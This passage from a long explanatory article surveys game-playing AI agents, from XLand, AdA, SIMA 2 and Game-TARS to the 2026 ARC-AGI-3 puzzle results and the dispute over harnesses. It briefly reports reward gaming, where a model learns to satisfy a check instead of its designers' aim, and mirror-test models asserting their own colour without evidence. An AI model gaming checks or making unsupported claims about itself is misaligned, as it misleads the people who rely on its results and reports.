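| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 38 | 38 | 71 | 19 |
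| Ministral 3 14B | 10 | 0 | 24 | 33 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with a clear mirror, but it also chose correctly in about half the trials without one, when it could only have been guessing or using some unintended cue. The mirror raised its success rate by just under 40 percentage points. It raised Qwen 3.6 Plus's by 57 points, which is stronger evidence that Qwen used its reflection. The mirror made hardly any difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

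Looking in the mirror was not the main difficulty. Gemma4 26B had the mirror in view at some point in every trial and correctly named its own colour at some point in 91% of them, but it went to the right cube in only 57%. With the false statement, Gemini 2.5 Flash named its true colour at some point in 95% of trials and chose the right cube in 33%. Naming the right colour at some point is weak evidence that a model knew its colour, because a model that kept changing its answer would eventually name the right one.

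The models also made claims without evidence. With no mirror in the room, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated a colour for itself in every trial, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 95%. In 62% of trials with a mirror, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a colour before the mirror came into view. When the instructions contained a false colour, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success fell from 91% to 14%, although it saw the mirror every time. A model's account of itself can evidently depend more on what it is told than on what it can see.

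The version with other agents resembles the self-finding games, since a model should identify its own reflection by checking which one moves when it does. But the other agents could have the same colour as the model, so a model that mistook another agent's reflection for its own could still choose the right cube. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in this version than in the supposedly easier one with a clear mirror and no other agents. The samples were also small. The percentages and error margins correspond to 21 trials per model in each version, so one trial changes a result by almost five percentage points.

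Ziliotto and colleagues present the experiment as a test of a practical ability and make no claim about self-awareness. They add that the models may rely on what they learned about mirrors in training. The same doubt applies to the mirror test in animals, which chimpanzees, dolphins and elephants have passed. Some researchers take success as a sign of self-awareness, while others think an animal could succeed by matching the movements it feels with those it sees. The experiment also concerns only the colour of a simulated body, which a camera can check. A model's statements about its own goals or reasoning are harder to test because they can't be checked against an image.

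## Training on many games, and what later systems kept

Most of the agents that failed on altered games had trained on a single game. Some CoinRun agents trained on many levels, but always with the same objective. DeepMind varied the objective as well as the surroundings and the other players, to test whether a single network could then handle games it had never played.

### XLand

XLand is a simulated 3D playground in which a program generates the games. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built each task from a world, a goal for each player, and policies to control the other players. The worlds differ in their floors and ramps and in where the cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs lie. A goal is a logical formula about what is near, on, holding or seeing what, for example:

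```
goal  =  (I hold the purple sphere AND I am near the yellow sphere)
         OR
         (I am near the yellow sphere AND I see the opponent)
```

The agent earns one point for every time step at which its formula is true, and an episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. Hide and seek needs only one relation per player, since the seeker's goal is to see the opponent and the hider's is not to be seen. The agent receives a first-person image, its own goal and a signal about what it is holding. It doesn't receive the reward as an input, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

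Most random tasks would be too hard for a beginner to learn from, so the program keeps adjusting the training tasks to the agent's current ability. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The first two generations earned reward for making their goal true and then false again, which encouraged them to tinker with the world. In one experiment, removing the task adjustment lowered the agent's scores on its weakest tasks by about 65%.

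The test set contained 11,746 tasks, none of them used in training. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of these, and Stooke and colleagues found that the remaining tasks were impossible for people too. Earning some reward is a low standard, because one rewarded time step out of 900 is enough. They also scored the agent relative to the best mixture of agents they had trained, and its median score was 112%. These figures are good evidence of breadth, but they don't show how well the agent plays compared with a person.

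Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. In one puzzle, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one without putting the black and yellow cubes near each other. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent shuffled the cubes for about 50 seconds until it came across an arrangement that worked, then stopped. It could recognise success and had a useful fallback when it didn't know what to do, but it showed no sign of having worked out the answer in advance.

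The agent's failures often reflected what its training had left out. No training world contained a pit without an exit, and when a test world did, the agent fell in and stayed there. It also failed to lead another player to a particular floor. That player was following it around, but the agent would have had to experiment with the player's behaviour to discover this.

Stooke and colleagues ran a test similar to the new goals that Lake and colleagues proposed for Frostbite. In 500 simple tasks, they changed the agent's goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost exactly as well as when it started afresh with the new goal. DQN has no way to switch goals like this. But every XLand goal describes the state of the world at one moment, so none can express "touch every ice floe exactly once", which depends on what happened earlier.

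Broad training also made later learning faster. On a selection of the hand-written tasks, the agent reached at least 39% of the best possible score without practice and 77% after 100 million further steps. An agent with no earlier training reached 9% with the same practice and earned no reward on most of the tasks. Those 100 million steps took about half an hour to compute but equal 154 days of play at the game's normal speed.

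### Learning without changing the weights

DeepMind's next agent, AdA (short for Adaptive Agent), learns the rules of a new game within minutes, as a person can. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) adds rules to XLand that change what objects do. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The game can hide some or all of these rules, so the agent has to discover them by experiment.

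AdA plays each task several times in a row. The world resets after each trial, which lasts 10 to 40 seconds, but the agent's memory does not. The agent's inputs include its previous action and reward. During training, reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights. The agent gets more reward if it uses early trials to inform later ones, so it learns how to learn from its recent experience. During testing, its weights are fixed, and all further learning takes place in its memory. Researchers call this approach meta-reinforcement learning.

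An invented game illustrates what memory adds. In this game, one of six pairs of objects produces the object the player needs, and choosing a wrong pair ends the trial.

| | Trial 1 | Trial 3 | Trial 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, guessing each time | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
| Chance of success, remembering earlier trials | 1 in 6 | 3 in 6 | 6 in 6 |

AdA behaved much like the second player. In a task named Wrong Pair Disappears, it tried different combinations, sometimes reaching a dead end, and then repeated the right one more efficiently. On more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks, its score in the last trial was higher when it was given more trials. It had trained with at most six trials per task but kept improving when given up to 13.

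Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved from trial to trial, and AdA improved at least as quickly, particularly in the first few trials. People reported a lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that requires using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand.

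Agents trained on a more varied pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the larger network gained more from the added variety. Agents whose memory let them look back at individual earlier moments adapted, while those with an ordinary recurrent network, which summarises the past in a fixed set of numbers, did not.

Unlike the original DQN, AdA has a long memory, a record of its own actions, and a policy that changes when it learns something new. Its training took 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of play at normal speed. Its score on Chollet's measure of intelligence therefore depends on what one counts. If the trained agent is the learner, it acquires new skills very efficiently, but training also gave it extensive prior knowledge of XLand, which lowers its score.

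### A proof of concept, and what came after it

In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called XLand "the GPT-1 of agent/goal-directed AGI" and described it as the proof of concept. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and GPT-1 was the modest first model in the series that led to ChatGPT. Kokotajlo expected two more papers and a few orders of magnitude more computing power to produce a goal-directed equivalent of GPT-3.

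AdA fits this forecast quite well, since it improved with larger networks, longer memories and more tasks. But the XLand agents generalise across a narrow range of tasks, because the physics is always the same and every goal combines a few relations between simple shapes. An agent can be good at billions of such tasks without knowing what a door or a campfire is. The agents that later played commercial games learned about such things mostly from text and photographs, and not at all from XLand.

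DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was an early attempt to train one network on very different tasks. With a single set of weights, it could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. It learned mostly by imitating recordings of agents that had each trained on one task, so its range showed that one network could hold many practised skills, not that it could handle a new one. John Carmack, the programmer behind Doom and Quake who now runs the AI company Keen Technologies, writes in his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) that learning other games first made it harder for Gato to learn a new one.

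### Five hundred games and a keyboard

More recent results show the opposite effect, although with a much larger model and far more data. *Game-TARS* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) presents an agent that began as a vision-language model and then trained on recordings from more than 500 games, along with image captions, question answering and ordinary computer tasks. It plays every game using only the mouse and keyboard, so recordings from different games have the same format.

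The clearest evidence of transfer comes from Minecraft, an open-world building game. Trained on a limited amount of data, the agent completed 42% of its Minecraft tasks. Adding 200 billion tokens (small units of data) from other games raised this to 65%, and adding the captions, questions and computer tasks raised it to 72%. Experience with other games clearly helped, but the total amount of data grew at each step, so the result doesn't show whether variety helped more than the same amount of extra Minecraft data would have.

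Minecraft was in the training data, so ByteDance's researchers also tested the agent on games that were not. It did better than first-time human players in two of four browser games, a jumping game and a flying game. It also outscored GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on almost every map of a version of the shooting game Doom. Those three models had no comparable training in playing games, so the result suggests such training carries over to a new title. It may not carry over to a new genre, since the agent had trained on hundreds of popular games of many types.

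The browser-game comparison has two weaknesses. The software paused each game while the model was computing, but not for people. The scores are also the best of at least five runs for the model and the best of at least four people, so they are a poor measure of typical play. A player who passes a level 30% of the time has an 83% chance of passing it at least once in five attempts.

The ByteDance project also ran into a shortcut. In its recordings, over 90% of actions simply repeat the action before, because players hold keys down. A network can therefore predict most actions correctly by copying the last one. ByteDance's researchers reduced the weight of repeated actions in training, halving it with each repetition:

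| Training | All actions predicted correctly | Changes of action predicted correctly | Success in combat tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 59% | 12% | 15% |
| Less weight on repeats | 47% | 39% | 22% |

The network with the lower overall accuracy played better. Imitating people on a huge scale does not remove the problem of shortcuts, and someone still had to notice this one and change the training.

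### SIMA 2

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is a similar agent, and its tests separate the effects of pretraining and game training more clearly. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes training Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's Gemini model, on recordings of people playing while following written instructions, and then with reinforcement learning. The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. It trained in ten environments, seven of them commercial games, and on those it completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players.

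The team then tested both agents in Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game from 2024. The agents had not trained on either game. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each. Of 50 types of Minecraft task, SIMA 2 completed 26 at least some of the time, while SIMA 1 completed only two, digging up dirt and fighting spiders.

People also found these tasks hard. Experienced gamers who had never played either game succeeded on their first attempts at about 32% of a selection of ASKA tasks and 19% of a selection of Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team suggests that the agent is approaching the level of a person new to the games, but cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People failed mostly because they ran out of time, while the agent failed mostly because it explored poorly. People also improved so fast that they no longer counted as beginners after two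 or three tasks.

Both SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 had met campfires in other games, but campfires look different in ASKA. SIMA 1 struggled to apply the idea there. SIMA 2 looked around, said that something in the distance might be a campfire, went to check and reported that it had found one. Applying a known idea to something that looks different is part of what structural abstraction requires, and the pixel-trained Atari agents showed little sign of it. DORA managed something similar between Breakout and Pong, but with considerable help from its designers.

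Much of this probably comes from Gemini, the model SIMA 2 is built on, whose pretraining data included a lot about campfires. Minecraft is also one of the most widely discussed games in the world, so the pretraining data may have covered it extensively even though SIMA 2 was never trained to play it. ASKA is a better test of how the agent handles an unfamiliar game because it is so recent.

Neither pretraining nor game training seems to have been sufficient by itself in 2025. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, even though the team worked hard on their prompts. SIMA 1, which had game training and a pretrained vision system but had learned language from scratch, did badly in the new games. Comparing SIMA 1 with SIMA 2 isn't a controlled experiment, though, because they also differ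 in their networks, data and use of reinforcement learning.

SIMA 2 could also improve in a new game without human demonstrations. In ASKA, one Gemini model proposed tasks, the agent attempted them, and another Gemini model scored video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts. At first it reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. Eventually it reached that score on all of them, and its average was higher than that of experienced players.

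That comparison favours the agent, since it was trained to get high scores from Gemini, which also gave the final scores. In a separate, more convincing test, a person gave instructions, and the improved agent got much further through the game than the original and built a shelter within an hour. The team repeated the process in photorealistic worlds generated by the model Genie 3. Training in city scenes improved the agent's scores on most tasks in natural landscapes, although Gemini was again the judge.

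### Whether games teach anything else

If playing games developed general reasoning, a model might get better at mathematics or science after learning to play. The SIMA Team tested for this, mainly to check that game training had not destroyed Gemini's existing knowledge. The table shows the change in score relative to the original model.

| Test | After imitating human players | After reinforcement learning as well |
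|---|---|---|
| Programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science questions | −16.3% | −19.5% |

A model that had solved 60 of 100 mathematics problems would now solve about 51. The team calls the losses minor, and they are small compared with those in other projects, where training on actions alone destroyed a model's ability to hold a conversation. The team had mixed ordinary text and image data into the training to prevent this. But all three scores fell, so there is no sign that skill in games improved reasoning outside games.

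This is weak evidence about games in general. Most of the tasks were short, such as gathering wood or opening a menu, and needed good mouse control more than long chains of reasoning. A game that made a model reason explicitly before each move might have a different effect. In the Game-TARS experiments, reasoning at every step more than doubled the agent's score in the number puzzle 2048, from 445 to 986, but nearly halved it in Doom, from 13.2 to 7.2. In fast games like Doom, the reasoning sometimes ended in the false conclusion that the goal had already been reached, and the agent stopped acting.

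### What passed into general-purpose models

Some of the methods used to train networks on Atari games were carried over to today's language models, though the networks themselves were not. The most direct link is PPO, which was used to train many of the agents in the HackAtari and CoinRun experiments. OpenAI introduced it in 2017, tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, and used it for the Dota 2 system OpenAI Five. OpenAI later used PPO to train the language models behind ChatGPT, with a reward from a second network that predicted which answers people would prefer.

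PPO works for both because it needs only a policy and a score. It makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, but limits how far one round of training can go:

```
ratio      =  new probability of the action / old probability
objective  =  min( ratio × A,  clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × A )
```

Here A, the advantage, measures how much better the action did than expected, and "clip" keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. If an action had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and then stops rising, which removes the incentive to raise the probability further based on one batch of experience. The action is a joystick movement in a game and the next token in a language model.

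Later systems also kept the checkable reward. An Atari score requires no human judge, so an agent can practise for as long as its designers can pay for the computing. AI companies now train language models in a similar way on mathematics problems with known answers and on programs that must pass tests. SIMA 2's reinforcement learning works the same way. Each task consists of a saved moment in a game, an instruction and a function that checks the result, for instance by reading text on the screen. An old weakness of this method is that a model learns to satisfy the check, which may not match what its designers wanted. The SIMA Team made its tests stricter for this reason. In some tasks, a message now has to stay on the screen for several seconds, so that an agent can't succeed by passing through the right menu by accident.

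Self-play has been harder to transfer. AlphaZero improved by playing against itself, and XLand's agents trained against earlier generations. Self-play worked for AlphaZero because every game of chess has a result, but most conversations have no winner. The closest equivalent in SIMA 2 is that one model sets tasks for another at the edge of the second model's ability, which also resembles how XLand and AdA selected training tasks.

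These methods could not supply knowledge of the world. When a user tells SIMA 2 to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it goes to the red one. It can also follow instructions in French or Chinese, although all its game training was in English. The network acquired these abilities by predicting what comes next in text and images that people had produced for other purposes, rather than from game scores.

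### What researchers made of it

Researchers who have worked on both approaches disagree about whether the years spent on games were a detour. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, explained in 2021 why the company had closed its robotics team, which had used reinforcement learning in simulation to teach a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The team had expected to get very far with data the system generated itself. Zaremba had come to think that pretraining could make a model more capable with far fewer resources, but that robotics had too little data for it.

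In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, called the turn to Atari a misstep. In his view, researchers tried to build complete agents before they had networks with good representations of the world. He said language models later provided those representations, and useful agents could then build on them.

David Silver and Richard Sutton drew nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2025 essay. They argued that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people already know, and that useful human data is running short. They said future agents should therefore learn mostly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards that come from the environment. The essay continues the argument that reward is enough, but its subject is what AI systems should learn from next.

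SIMA 2 partly supports both sides. Its performance in new games seems to depend heavily on pretraining, as Karpathy would expect. Its gains in ASKA came from its own experience, as Silver and Sutton would hope, although a model trained on human data supplied the tasks and rewards. Most of its game training consisted of imitating human players, so its general success isn't evidence for reinforcement learning in particular.

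Carmack has gone back to Atari games. He doesn't dispute that language models are valuable, but he thinks people outside the field rarely appreciate how such a model can "know everything without learning anything". He wants systems that learn from a stream of interaction, as animals do, and he gives practical reasons for studying them on old games. Companies made the games to sell, so researchers couldn't design them to suit their own methods. The games are also varied, and there is a decade of results to compare with. He also thinks that moving to Minecraft or Pokémon would add complications without solving the problems that remain in simpler games.

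One of those problems is forgetting. If an agent masters one game and then trains on others for millions of steps, it plays almost at random when it returns to the first, although it relearns the game faster than it first learned it. People keep much of a skill for years without practice. XLand, Gato and SIMA 2 avoid the worst of this forgetting by mixing many tasks throughout training. Carmack considers that much easier than learning tasks one after another, because each update to the network draws on varied experience.

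After weeks of mastering dozens of games, an agent should pick up a new one quickly, but Carmack observes that even the best agents start each new game by playing "like an idiot". He describes a contest based on the Sonic games that was meant to reward this kind of transfer, but the winners learned each test from scratch. He proposes a benchmark that takes an agent through a series of games several times and counts only the scores from the last round, so the agent has to learn quickly and remember what it learned. It should at least beat BBF, which learns each game from scratch.

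Carmack's third complaint is that the usual software waits for the agent to choose an action, as if Atari were a board game. His company built a version with a real console, a camera pointed at the screen and motors that move the joystick. Actions then take effect after a delay, as they do for people, whose reactions take more than 160 milliseconds. Older model-free methods get somewhat worse with the delay. Many newer, more efficient methods fail badly, because their predictive models are built for actions that take effect immediately. Some of the progress on Atari therefore depended on the game waiting for the agent, which would not happen for a robot.

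Carmack and Sutton now work together, but Sutton favours agents that learn from each moment as it arrives and store no recordings. Carmack doubts that such agents could learn varied tasks over several days, and says storing every observation is practical. He also worries somewhat that large pretrained models will make the whole research programme unnecessary. To be convinced, he would need to see a language model carefully learn to perform well in an environment absent from its training data, even if it did so very inefficiently.

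## How general-purpose models do in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games, is an attempt to provide the kind of unfamiliar environment that Carmack asked for. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, designed the games to be unlike existing ones. When it released them in March 2026, the best language models scored below 1%. In September one model scored 99.9%, but people disagree about how much of that result is due to the model rather than the software around it.

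### Games without instructions

Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise cover only the format of its replies.

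*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line. The player has to discover both this rule and the goal, which is to cover every yellow target with the pieces. The third level adds a mirror line that can move and lets the player select pieces.

Like the earlier ARC puzzles, the games require only very basic knowledge, which here includes knowing that things fall and bounce and that some things act with a purpose. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". In experiments by Dubey and colleagues, familiar pictures such as keys helped people guess what to do, but neither people nor models get that help here. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

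Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests companies' models on another 55, the semi-private set, and keeps a further 55 fully private for its competition. The hidden games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so scores on the public set are not comparable with scores on the hidden sets.

ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level, so up to eight of the ten may have failed. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games this way, and the three sets contain 135.

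### Scoring by moves

A player's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people:

```
level score  =  min( 1.15,  (h / a)² )          0 if the level is unfinished

game score   =  min( C,  Σ (w × level score) / Σ w )
```

Here a is the number of moves the player took, and h is the median number among first-time human players who finished the level. The weight w is the level's number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. C is the finished levels' share of the total weight, and it stops a player from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The final score is the average over all games. (The paper's printed equation squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but its text gives a maximum of 115%.)

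Suppose a game has five levels, as in the paper's own examples, and an agent finishes three of them.

| Level | Human moves | Agent's moves | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | unfinished | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | unfinished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.65 and the weights to 15, so the game score is 31%. The cap C is 6/15, or 40%, so it doesn't lower the score. On level 2, the agent took twice as many moves as the median person and got a quarter of the credit, because the formula squares the ratio of their move counts.

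The human figure leaves out everyone who gave up on a level, so 100% is the standard of a typical successful player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48%. But the comparison may also favour models, because only moves count towards the score and a model can think at length without lowering it. Human testers had little reason to think for long before pressing a key, since ARC Prize paid them $5 for each game they solved, however many moves they took.

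### Which of the old objections the games test

ARC Prize says that the ARC-AGI-3 games require exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning. Each corresponds to something that critics found missing in Atari agents. DQN explored by pressing keys at random. That rarely works here, because the designers aimed for levels that random play solves less than once in 10,000 attempts. The later levels reuse rules in new layouts, so a player that had only memorised good moves for particular screens would fail. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests structural abstraction within a game. The player must also work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

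The games test goals only in a limited way, however, because the designer fixes what counts as winning and the player discovers that goal rather than choosing one. Winning never becomes undesirable halfway through, as it would in a devaluation test. A player may need to find out which pieces respond to its keys, a simple part of a self-model, but the scoring doesn't measure this separately. The games also don't test whether a player remembers one game after learning many others, which was one of Carmack's complaints.

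ARC-AGI-3 also says little about vision, since ARC Prize normally gives models each screen as rows of numbers, one for each cell's colour.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

The table gives the main results on the semi-private games. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its observations, memory and tools.

| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
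| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Progress was slow at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a jump to 30.16% with reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, set to "high". There was no time to test the maximum setting.

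ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

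| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness but almost none with the other. With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible reply, which the harness can carry forward.

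With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than models even after models could finish the games. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human testers cost about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

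Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, followed in November by 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The list doesn't show which harness each model used, but its score for Astra is the one obtained with the Provider Adapter, so the other high scores may come from similar conditions. But Inkling 2 Small, also from November, scored only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, despite scoring 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles without interaction.

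### Whether the model or the harness does the work

A language model's weights stay fixed while it plays, as AdA's did, so whatever it learns about a new game must be in its context, the text and images it receives again before each move. If the harness deletes part of the context, the model loses part of what it has learned.

OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the limit allows at most about 43 screens. One move can produce up to seven screens of animation, and at that rate the limit covers only about six moves. For comparison, the human medians for the public games add up to about 685 moves per game.

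OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its own products. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's view that general-purpose settings are fair if every developer can use them and nobody designed them for ARC-AGI-3. He saw a potential problem in giving different models different settings, but thought it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

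The claim in that headline compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. On the public games, Opus 5 scored 40.68% with the ordinary harness, slightly more than Sol with the improved one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects news reports, including TNW's own, that made a similar mistake by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

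ARC Prize had good reason for its original policy of minimal help. Before release, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a harness can contain its designers' knowledge of particular games, in which case the score partly measures that knowledge.

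That concern applies much less to retained reasoning and compaction. A person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and it seems odd to call the game a test of learning while deleting a model's equivalent memory. The 99.9% is therefore the more relevant result for judging whether Astra can learn a new game. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. TNW's title goes too far, because the best score under the Standard harness alone rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, and that gain came from the models.

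### VISTA

Han and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took the idea of a better memory further with VISTA, a harness that gives the model an image of the board and stores every screen in full, including each frame of an animation. The model can retrieve any earlier screen, enlarge part of it, or read the exact colours of chosen cells. It also keeps two files of notes, one on how the game works and one on the current level.

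The model plays every game with the same harness and short prompt. Before each move, it writes a prediction of what it will see, and afterwards it records what changed. In one game, after the board reset, it retrieved four screens from the previous 22 turns and used them to reconstruct a map.

With VISTA, both models finished all 25 public games. Claude Opus 5 scored 100.00, compared with 40.68 in ARC Prize's test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.00, compared with 13.33. Opus 5 used 7,302 moves in total, 57% fewer than the sum of the human medians. Sol matched or beat the human standard in every game except ls20, where it needed 1,135 moves, compared with a human total of 776. Some of Opus 5's gain may come from its reasoning effort, which was "extra high" with VISTA but only "high" in ARC Prize's test. VISTA's prompt also includes an instruction to use as few moves as possible, while ARC Prize's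 has no instruction about efficiency.

To find out which features mattered, Han and colleagues added them to Sol's harness one at a time.

| Step | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's harness, screens as text | 13.33 | |
| Images instead of text | 47.32 | 34.0 |
| More moves and more time | 51.66 | 4.3 |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82 | 14.2 |
| Two files of notes, and advice to build a model of the game | 70.05 | 4.2 |
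| Complete memory of past screens, with the ability to inspect them | 94.10 | 24.1 |
| Exact reading of colours | 99.00 | 4.9 |

In the second step, the researchers raised the move limit from five times the human median on each level to 2,000 moves for the whole game, because many runs had been ending before the model could finish. The gain from each feature may depend on the order in which they added the features.

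Despite the gain from the first step, the model probably did not need to see the games. When Han and colleagues put the text grids back into the complete harness, performance was about the same, though the model used slightly more moves. An image takes up about 308 tokens and a text grid about 4,000, so images let the model keep far more of the game in a limited context, which Han and colleagues suspect explains part of the gain. The first comparison is also less exact than the others because the starting score of 13.33 comes from ARC Prize's tests, which ran the model through a different interface. Most of the later improvement came from the continuous conversation and the memory of past screens, so memory seems to have mattered most throughout.

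In VISTA's harness, the open model GLM-5.3 Flash scored 66.93, far above its score in ARC Prize's harness but well below Sol's 99.00 with VISTA. Good memory let each model use more of its ability, but they still did not perform equally well.

Sol still read the board less reliably when the graphics changed. When Han and colleagues drew the same games in 3D, its score fell to 84.12 and it needed 20,640 moves, more than twice as many as before. The rules were the same, so the extra difficulty presumably came from interpreting the images. Nobody tested people on the 3D versions.

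### Writing the rules as a program

Most other systems with near-perfect scores on the public games ask a language model to write the game's rules as computer code. The details vary, but the general method is this:

1. The model reads the screen as a grid of numbers and tries some moves.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each move will change the screen.
3. It runs the program on the moves it has already made and corrects any wrong predictions.
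4. It searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that should win, then plays them in the real game.

EMPA worked in a similar way, but its designers gave it the language its games were written in. A language model can use an ordinary programming language, so it has to come up with suitable kinds of objects and rules itself, though it has seen a lot of game code in training.

The best-known of these systems are Schema (unrelated to Vicarious' Schema Networks), ewma_sv, Retrodict and Tycho. The table compares them with VISTA on the public games, using figures that Han and colleagues collected for GPT-5.6 Sol.

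| System | Writes the rules as a program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's harness | No | 13.33 |
| Schema | Yes | 95.35 |
| ewma_sv | Yes | 98.97 |
| VISTA | No | 99.00 |
| Retrodict | Yes | 99.86 |
| Tycho | Yes | 100.00 |

Writing a program works well but isn't necessary, because VISTA's models did about as well by reasoning in ordinary language. With the Standard harness, which doesn't let a model run code, GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for its notes that was partway between a program and ordinary language. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record planned changes to two mechanisms in a game.

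In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and Astra built its own tools. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against the real game. ARC Prize gave its first competition prize of 2026 to The Duck, a small open-source language model that also plays by writing and running code, in Python.

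It was hard to tell whether Atari agents had learned plans or rules, and researchers had to use probes and edits to look for them inside the trained network. In this kind of system, the world model is a program that anyone can read, and the system demonstrably uses it to choose its moves. The method suits ARC-AGI-3 particularly well because its games have tidy grids and no random events. Han and colleagues expect the method to become harder to use as environments become more visually complex, because someone or something has to describe all the relevant details in code.

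### Leaked games and lucky moves

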